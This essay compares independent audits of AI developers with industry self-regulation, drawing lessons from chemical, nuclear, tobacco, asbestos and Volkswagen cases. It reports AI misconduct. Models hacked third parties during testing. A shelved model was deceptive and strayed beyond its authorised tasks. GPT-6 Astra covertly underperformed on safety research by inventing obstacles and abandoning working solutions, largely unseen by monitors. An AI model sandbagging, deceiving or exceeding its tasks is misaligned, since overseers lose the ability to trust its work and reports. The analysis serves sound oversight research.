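# Independent Auditing of AI Developers Compared with Industry Self-Regulation

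## What independent audits and self-regulation are

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside party systematically examines evidence the public cannot see to decide whether the company's safety claims are true and whether it meets the standards that apply to it. Under self-regulation, companies or their trade bodies write the safety rules, apply them and check the results themselves, without being legally required to. A developer is a company that trains AI models. The debate over the two approaches is mostly about the few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

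Self-regulation came first. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites a count of 634 "soft law" programmes for AI as of 2019, which are sets of expectations that no government can directly enforce. About 95% of them dated from 2015 or later. Statutes have followed, but many leave companies to check themselves. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, most suppliers of high-risk systems can certify their own compliance. Lawyers call the general approach "enforced self-regulation", in which the law requires a firm to assess its own risks and write its own plan for managing them. Much of what governments have done about AI so far takes this hybrid form.

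### Who does the checking

Older industries classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as an AI developer's internal safety team does. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines a supplier. For example, a city might test a face recognition system for bias before buying it. A third-party audit is carried out by someone "ostensibly independent", according to *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems across industries (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

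The term "third-party audit" has been used for very different arrangements. One example is a non-profit's assessment, which Facebook commissioned in 2018, of the human rights effects of the company's entry into Myanmar. Another is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewing a medical AI tool before it goes on sale, where the device maker has no choice of reviewer. For judging AI oversight, it is more useful to ask whether the auditor answers to the company that employs it, the company that hired it, or somebody else, such as a legislature, a court or a licensing body.

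Developers can have legitimate reasons for hiring outside assessors that have little to do with auditing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists "supplementation" as one such use, in which assessors provide expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, mainly to help the developer run its own assessment rather than to check its safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, though with the developers' consent.

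An audit is broader than an evaluation, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it. It defines verification as confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. In the frontier audit it proposes, a rigorous outsider with deep access to non-public information does both. Suppose a developer says that its model will not help anyone make a pathogen. An evaluator puts several hundred questions to the model and reports a score. An auditor would also want to know whether the tested model is the one on sale, whether the company left out results from other tests, and who decided that the score was good enough.

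An inspection is often narrower than an audit because a complaint or a sign of unusual risk prompts it, but it is stronger because public officials go in and look, as they do in nursing homes. Regulation means making and enforcing binding rules. An auditor needs a standard to measure against but need not have written it. This becomes a problem when the only standard is the developer's own safety framework (a published document stating which risks it tracks and how it will respond), because an honest auditor can then certify full compliance with weak commitments. Brundage and colleagues accept this and say that auditing complements regulation but does not replace it.

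### Why outsiders need an auditor

AI developers have information about their models that outsiders cannot see, such as training data, failed tests, near misses, and systems used only by their own staff. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of how a safeguard works would help people break it. Developers therefore cannot safely publish everything, but an independent auditor could examine the confidential material and report a conclusion without disclosing the rest.

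The developer also gains from speed and bears only part of the harm. In August 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) pointed to that summer's disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. The victims had no part in the tests. In a hypothetical release decision, a month's delay would cost a developer $50 million and prevent harm with an expected cost of $200 million, of which the developer would pay a fifth through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting would save the developer $40 million but cost it $50 million, so it would release even if everyone in the company were honest. Yet waiting would have left the developer and everyone else $150 million better off in total.

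An audit gives buyers, insurers and regulators information they can use to shift costs onto a developer, although the audit itself does not change the developer's share. A buyer can go elsewhere, an insurer can raise the premium, and a regulator can impose a fine. Without that information, careful developers tend to be at a disadvantage in the market. Brundage and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, in which responsible developers pay more for safety while careless ones make the same claims at lower expense.

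The argument from superior knowledge is limited because developers do not understand their own models very well. Hadfield and Clark stress that no human writes the rules inside a trained model, and that its designers cannot foresee all the uses people will find for it. Outsiders also lack reliable ready-made tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure. An auditor can tell the public what the developer already knows, but learning what the developer does not know takes new discoveries. Outsiders do sometimes make them. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and US institutes found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Those developers had invited the testers in, so their response is weak evidence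 of how a reluctant company would respond.

### Independence, authority and distrust

The case for strong auditing rests on three properties that people often treat as one, though an auditor can have any of them without the others. An auditor is independent if neither its income nor its conclusions depend on the company. It has authority if the law lets it obtain evidence, publish findings and trigger consequences. It is distrustful if it treats a claim as unproven until the evidence supports it.

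A university laboratory that takes no industry money might review a developer's safety report by checking whether the conclusions follow from the printed figures. The laboratory is independent, but it cannot demand the raw data and it takes the figures as given. The US Federal Aviation Administration had ample legal authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, yet it left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Brundage and colleagues read the two crashes that followed as a lesson in "excessive self-certification and deference". A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its network, has a professional duty to distrust every defence, but the company still picks the tester, sets the scope, pays the invoice and can ignore the report.

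A law that requires "independent audits" may therefore ensure only one of the three properties. Evidence that one property works also does not show that all three work together.

### The four conditions

An audit reduces harm only if the auditor examines the hazard, finds it and reports it truthfully, and the company then changes what it does. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

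For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software without measuring whether errors differed between demographic groups. Nobody had bribed or misled the institute, but Raji and colleagues recount that this omission led it to miss that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The FDA does look at the right thing in AI medical devices, but Raji and colleagues report that it has largely deferred to company benchmarks that use limited, retrospective data and may not reveal a real fault. Truthful reporting can fail after the auditor has finished. When the hiring-software firm HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, HireVue mediated publication of the findings, and the public received conflicting accounts of them. The last condition fails when a company ignores the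 audit report.

An audit works only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the audit works in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). Making one condition certain raises this only to 51%. If any condition never holds, the audit never works.

The same test applies to self-regulation, but the likely weak points differ. An internal team has the best access and often the best chance of finding a hazard, but it has difficulty reporting bad news to the people who want to release the system. An outside auditor can speak more freely but may see much less.

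A failed audit can also be worse than no audit because it can create false assurance, the confidence people place in a favourable audit that missed or left out a real problem. A buyer who would have been wary of an unaudited product becomes less careful. Companies can produce a similar effect by using an auditor's name. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups, citing a method of the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action on two continents over its collection of people's photographs.

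Deterrence works differently, since a company may change its conduct because it expects an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the prospect of review may lead developers to invest in safeguards earlier, but they have not measured this effect. When deterrence works, harm falls even though the auditor finds nothing. This makes audit records hard to interpret, because a run of clean reports could come from well-behaved companies or from bad auditors. Deterrence also depends on the company believing that the four conditions would hold, and it affects only what the company expects the auditor to examine. A developer that knows the questions in advance may prepare for them without addressing the hazard.

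### Which harms an audit could reach

Brundage and colleagues sort the harms into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development; unintended behaviour by the system; information security failures, such as model theft; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. They compared these groups with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log. The groups covered every entry except those that involved no frontier system, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that caused little harm.

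Model theft is the easiest risk for an auditor to assess, because security firms already test networks and access controls, and the developer controls nearly everything that matters. For misuse, an auditor can test the safeguards and check whether the company watches for abuse, as long as the model stays on the company's servers. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can remove the safeguards. After that, an auditor can judge little beyond the decision to publish.

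Unintended behaviour is harder to audit because tests sample a tiny part of what a general-purpose system can do, and Brundage and colleagues expect future models to become more likely to underperform on purpose during evaluation. An auditor can plausibly say whether the developer looked hard for such behaviour and acted on what it found, but declaring the system safe would promise too much.

Harm to users builds up over weeks of conversation, so a test before release will mostly miss it. The evidence is in the company's usage records and complaints, and an auditor with access to those could detect much of the harm. But auditors may not be asked to look for it, because lawmakers have mostly focused on catastrophes. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, defines "critical safety incidents" as tampering with or theft of a model, catastrophic harm, loss of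 control and deception of the developer. Wider changes, such as mass unemployment or the slow loss of human skills, are outside the scope of an audit of any single company.

### Who argues for what

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be mostly private, overseen by a government that sets minimum standards, accredits auditors and punishes negligent ones. They doubt that agencies can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology, and they want to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. Hadfield and Clark go further. They want governments to set the outcomes and require developers to buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that opts in to oversight by a government-authorised private body gains protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Bills of this kind call the private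 bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

One objection is that this hands oversight to industry. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, describes the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC as suspicious of any regime that relies on voluntary compliance or outsources key parts of the process to companies. Their view suggests a government inspector, but capacity would be a problem. A 2022 bill in Congress that would have put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of algorithmic accountability provided for 75 new staff. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is more worried about political control, and prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under the White House. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead,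 so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong.

Trade groups have mostly opposed mandates. The Business Roundtable, TechNet and the Developers Alliance all did so in comments to NTIA. In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice opposed a state bill requiring annual audits. It argued that frontier safety has no recognised auditing standards and no certified auditors, so a compulsory audit would be "theater". However, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (September 2026) that OpenAI supports a federal audit requirement.

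Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Clark works at Anthropic, and NetChoice speaks for technology companies. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, and his institute, AVERI, takes money from an AI insurance firm that wants audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The two camps are closer than they sound on NetChoice's main factual point, because Brundage and colleagues write that frontier auditing as they define it does not yet exist. But NetChoice wants the standards and auditors in place before any duty to use them, whereas Hadfield, in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, expects the duty to create the profession by drawing money and talent into a science of measurement that few people now pay for.

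## What self-regulation has achieved

An audit regime costs money and can delay products, so it has to prevent more harm than companies already prevent by checking themselves. The best argument for self-regulation is that the people who understand a hazard usually work for the companies that create it. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) suggests that the chemical industry's own safety programme probably draws on more technical knowledge than the US workplace safety agency has. Government agencies lack such experts partly because they cannot match private salaries, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill.

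Companies can also act before a legislature does. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made AI safety commitments to the White House that would apply until regulations covered the same issues. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called the commitments a good first step, saying they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in use. A developer's staff can also test a model during training, and the company can hold back a release without waiting for a court or an agency.

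The argument against self-regulation is about incentives. A bad accident damages a whole industry's reputation, so each company gains from its competitors' spending on safety even if it spends nothing itself. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding alongside moral hazard, in which companies join a scheme and then neglect the work it requires, and a form of adverse selection in which the worst performers join to deflect criticism. Optimists reply that embarrassment in front of peers, shared know-how and changing norms can get members to comply without formal penalties. Economists have tested both views on the chemical industry, which has unusually good data.

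### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, worker safety, emergency planning and dealings with suppliers.

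The codes listed actions for companies to take but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company for persistent breaches but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

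King and Lenox could measure the results because US law required larger plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were wary of saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

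After 1990, emissions reductions sped up only among companies outside the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look successful. Judging AI self-regulation by whether the industry as a whole is getting safer could lead to the same mistake.

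Firms choose whether to join, which makes any comparison with non-members suspect. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used factors that would push a company to join without directly changing a given plant's emissions. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. From data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this would cancel more than three years of progress. The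 method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another. The estimate would be off if, for example, Dow's engineers took new techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that reduction would save $180 million a year. The contrast with pollution makes sense because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. They ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant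 reduction in accidents, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

### When certification became compulsory

The programme had no outside checks in its first years. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine, based on the percentages in Li and colleagues' 2014 draft. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not check for breaches of regulations. When the group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

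From 2005, members had to be certified by an independent third party every three years. Non-members did not, so economists could compare how the two groups changed. This comparison covers only one industry, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of self-regulation with and without an outside checker.

Third-party certification made no measurable difference in two studies of voluntary programs. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. An early version of the emissions study had suggested that members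 cut emissions more after certification, and Li and colleagues cited it in 2014 as a sign that outside checks could work where self-regulation was failing. The published paper does not include that finding.

These results count against the idea that outside certification can fix a weak programme. They count less against strong auditing, because the certifiers checked only management practices, under codes that set no limit on emissions. A certifier could therefore truthfully pass a plant that had all the right procedures even if its pollution was rising. A trade association, rather than the law, required certification, so a company that failed risked its membership but not its right to operate. A statistically insignificant result can also hide a modest benefit. Still, these studies put the burden of proof on those who propose to certify AI developers' management systems, since chemical companies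 have tried that and nobody has shown that it reduced harm.

King became more hopeful. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise". He also says that effective programmes tend to have a credible outside threat, impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules. The chemical industry added impartial checks, but the later studies suggest that these achieve little by themselves.

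### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear power is the standard example of self-regulation that works. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors.

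A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent five or six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the plant, where they watched crews deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and attitudes to safety. INPO discouraged checklists because it thought they would lead people to tick boxes. It paid industry salaries, so it did not face the shortage of experts that hampers government inspectorates.

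INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site scored 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. INPO did not publish the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged better-rated sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to satisfy the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

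The utilities oversaw INPO through its board, which could have made it lenient. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, calls the arrangement unusual because the industry also gave INPO "ample authority" to press individual members to change. INPO used this authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where from late 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep at work. When the owner's response was inadequate, INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. Its concerns prompted the Commission to order a shutdown. The owner then submitted a recovery plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

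Peach Bottom shows how much INPO's system relied on the state. INPO could embarrass the plant's owner, but the regulator closed the plant. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the federal agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that government regulation had already reduced competition between utilities, making it easier to share knowledge and lend each other staff. Every utility also knew that a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Utilities gained directly from safer operation too. An INPO executive told Camacho, for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

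INPO's own contribution is harder to establish. The commission credited the industry with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents, but said only that INPO "does appear to have helped". Every utility had joined, so there were no non-members to compare with, and federal inspectors also worked in the same plants. The case for INPO rests on a good safety record and a plausible account of how it works, which is weaker evidence than the chemical industry studies provide.

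INPO may also be losing influence. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others are start-ups that have never built a reactor. Meanwhile, the federal regulator planned to reduce its own plant inspections, partly because it judged the industry's safety culture to be so strong. This reasoning is risky if INPO works because a regulator backs it.

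### The record of AI developers

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 are the best test of whether they keep their promises, because the commitments were public and researchers later scored the companies on them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

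These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its models well but says nothing about it gets a zero, though Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable. They also scored generously. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored each item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the items, often because the commitments were vague.

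All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but this does not match their scores for individual companies.) Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Belonging to an industry body may help, but the members also build the most advanced models and have the most to publish about them.

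Since then, attention has moved to safety frameworks, which 12 companies published after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. An auditor would have the same problem even with full access to the company.

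A company can also rewrite its framework. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported on an outside review that found leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*). The best-known change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics who organised a public statement against the company that autumn cited the decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). Free riding makes a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do the hardest kind to keep, because the company that pauses bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Withdrawing the promise openly may be more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure, but a commitment that the company can cancel gives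 outsiders little protection when they need it.

The strongest evidence for self-regulation comes from OpenAI, which shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI looked for a hazard, found it, said so and gave up a planned launch, so all four conditions for a useful audit were met without an auditor. However, OpenAI had also written the standard and judged the result, and a company under more financial pressure could have judged differently.

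In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported a finding that outsiders would have struggled to make. Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. They gave the model matched coding tasks, describing the work as safety research in one version and as research to make AI more capable in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

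OpenAI deserves credit for the report, but the report also exposes a weakness in self-regulation. A developer that uses its own models to do safety research is partly relying on the models it is supposed to check. If a model does that work badly and hides it, the company may honestly report that it looked for a problem and found none. Neither OpenAI case shows how often developers find problems and release the model anyway.

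Governments have nevertheless kept asking for voluntary promises. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for pre-release vetting of models, and that companies could choose whether to take part. Developers that signed an accord at the White House in September are to hire outside auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but Duball describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

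### Which conditions hold for AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some ways that favor self-regulation. The companies that do most of the advanced work have the expertise and are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. But a new or foreign developer can stay out of any group they form, as the reactor start-ups have done, and a voluntary scheme cannot make it join.

A catastrophe that people blamed on AI would probably bring strict laws for every developer, so the companies have a common interest in preventing one. But smaller harms at one company can benefit its rivals, because a customer who loses trust in one chatbot can switch to another. Companies may still worry about their joint reputation, but King and Lenox warn that a trade body can protect it by changing public perceptions without fixing the problem.

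AI developers have no peer inspection system like INPO's. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance and helps its members share information, but it does not inspect or grade them. Peer inspection would require rival companies to show each other their most valuable secrets. The same objection arose when the commission suggested that the oil industry copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants and worry more about proprietary techniques. Oil & Gas Journal added that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that regulated utilities largely escape. AI developers compete at least as hard as oil companies, and an agreement among them to delay a model could look like a cartel even if safety were the only motive.

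No insurer has the leverage over AI developers that the nuclear insurer has over utilities. Compulsory liability insurance of the kind AI Frontiers proposes might give insurers that leverage, but they would first need a way to tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

The most important thing missing from AI self-regulation is probably a regulator to back it up. The European Union has binding rules, but the main US arrangements for frontier models still depend on companies' consent. Other industries show what can happen when the state relies on companies to regulate themselves. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". In offshore drilling,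 the death rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. US regulators had relied on standards from the industry's trade association, which was also its chief lobbyist, and one industry representative said that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

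Self-regulation should work best where a careless developer would hurt itself. For example, developers have good reason to prevent model theft, even if they publish little about how they do it, because a stolen model is a lost asset. They have much less reason to spend money to prevent harm to others, such as a cyberattack by a customer or a user's growing dependence. These harms are more like the chemical industry's emissions, which mostly affect other people, than its explosions, which also damage a company's own plants.

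Nobody can yet test this prediction for AI as economists did for chemicals. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report their emissions in the same form. There is no comparable public record of the harm each AI developer causes, so even a company that regulates itself well cannot convincingly prove it.

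## How companies have suppressed safety findings

An auditor works mostly from evidence that the developer holds. If the developer has hidden, destroyed or deliberately avoided collecting important evidence, even an honest and competent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion. Companies in other industries have done all three, and lawsuits and leaks have made enough of their files public to show how.

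### Tobacco

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company RJ Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 Reynolds and other manufacturers ran an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products did not injure health, and promised to fund research into the question and cooperate with public health authorities.

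The tobacco companies used the research they had promised as part of the concealment. John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded their chief executives to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to amplify sceptics, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The chairman of its scientific board testified in 1960 that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work was related to understanding how smoking affects health. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* records that a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

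The companies also withheld research by their own staff. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in a 1962 internal report that much of his department's data on cigarette smoke remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent.

Outsiders knew most of the science by 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking, but they could not prove that the companies' own scientists agreed. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* credits whistleblowers and litigation with bringing out the internal documents that proved it. The big releases came in the 1990s, about four decades after the Frank Statement. A 1998 settlement with US states dissolved the council, and Kessler's 2006 ruling barred the companies from recreating it.

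The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated that smoking kills roughly 480,000 Americans a year. Nobody knows how many of them would have quit, or never started, if tobacco companies had been candid. But in a January 1954 Gallup poll, only 41% of Americans said they thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer, compared with 92% by 1999.

### Asbestos

In 1918, doctors described X-ray signs of disease in 15 people exposed to asbestos. American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the cost, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. The evidence on cancer took much longer to come out. According to Lilienfeld's 1991 history, a group of asbestos companies paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York to run animal experiments from 1936, on condition that the companies owned the results and controlled publication. By 1943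 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had seen a strikingly high rate of tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos. After he died in 1946, the companies insisted that his successors cut the references to cancer before publishing in 1951.

Independent scientists established the danger of asbestos without seeing the companies' files. Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, led a 1964 conference that *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* describes as a turning point. The companies' correspondence surfaced in lawsuits only in the late 1970s, more than 30 years after Gardner's finding. The World Health Organization attributes over 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work.

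The asbestos industry continued to suppress safety findings after the practice became public. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* reports that the industry still promotes the "safe use" of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos. Former factory workers in Brazil interviewed for *Health, Work, Invisibilities and Collective Resistance in an Asbestos-Exposed Territory* said they had heard at work that chrysotile was harmless. The study attributes the silence to both the company and the state's oversight bodies, so official oversight did not prevent it.

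### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's case is probably the most useful one for an AI auditor, because the company built the deception into the product. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States. Volkswagen later admitted in a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that supervisors had realised the engine could not both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds, so the engineers wrote software to recognise that sequence. The emissions controls worked properly during a test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

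Volkswagen staff objected repeatedly to the function. In May 2006 one engineer emailed colleagues that it was pure "cycle-beating" and absolutely could not go into the American car in that form. In November a senior supervisor heard the objections, told the team to continue and instructed them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 some customers' cars developed faults. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then refined the software so that it also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which doesn't happen when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told their owners that it was an improvement.

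Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year afterwards, California's air regulator asked increasingly detailed questions, and the company blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The regulator also asked Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, whether its larger engines had the same problem. Audi's staff falsely said no on 24 March 2015, and the regulator approved the cars the next day.

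Regulators got the truth from Volkswagen after running more tests themselves and threatening not to approve its 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with the regulator in California. An employee departed from the script and told the regulator that some cars controlled emissions differently in laboratory tests than on the road. Two weeks later, Volkswagen formally admitted to using a defeat device. Around that time, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

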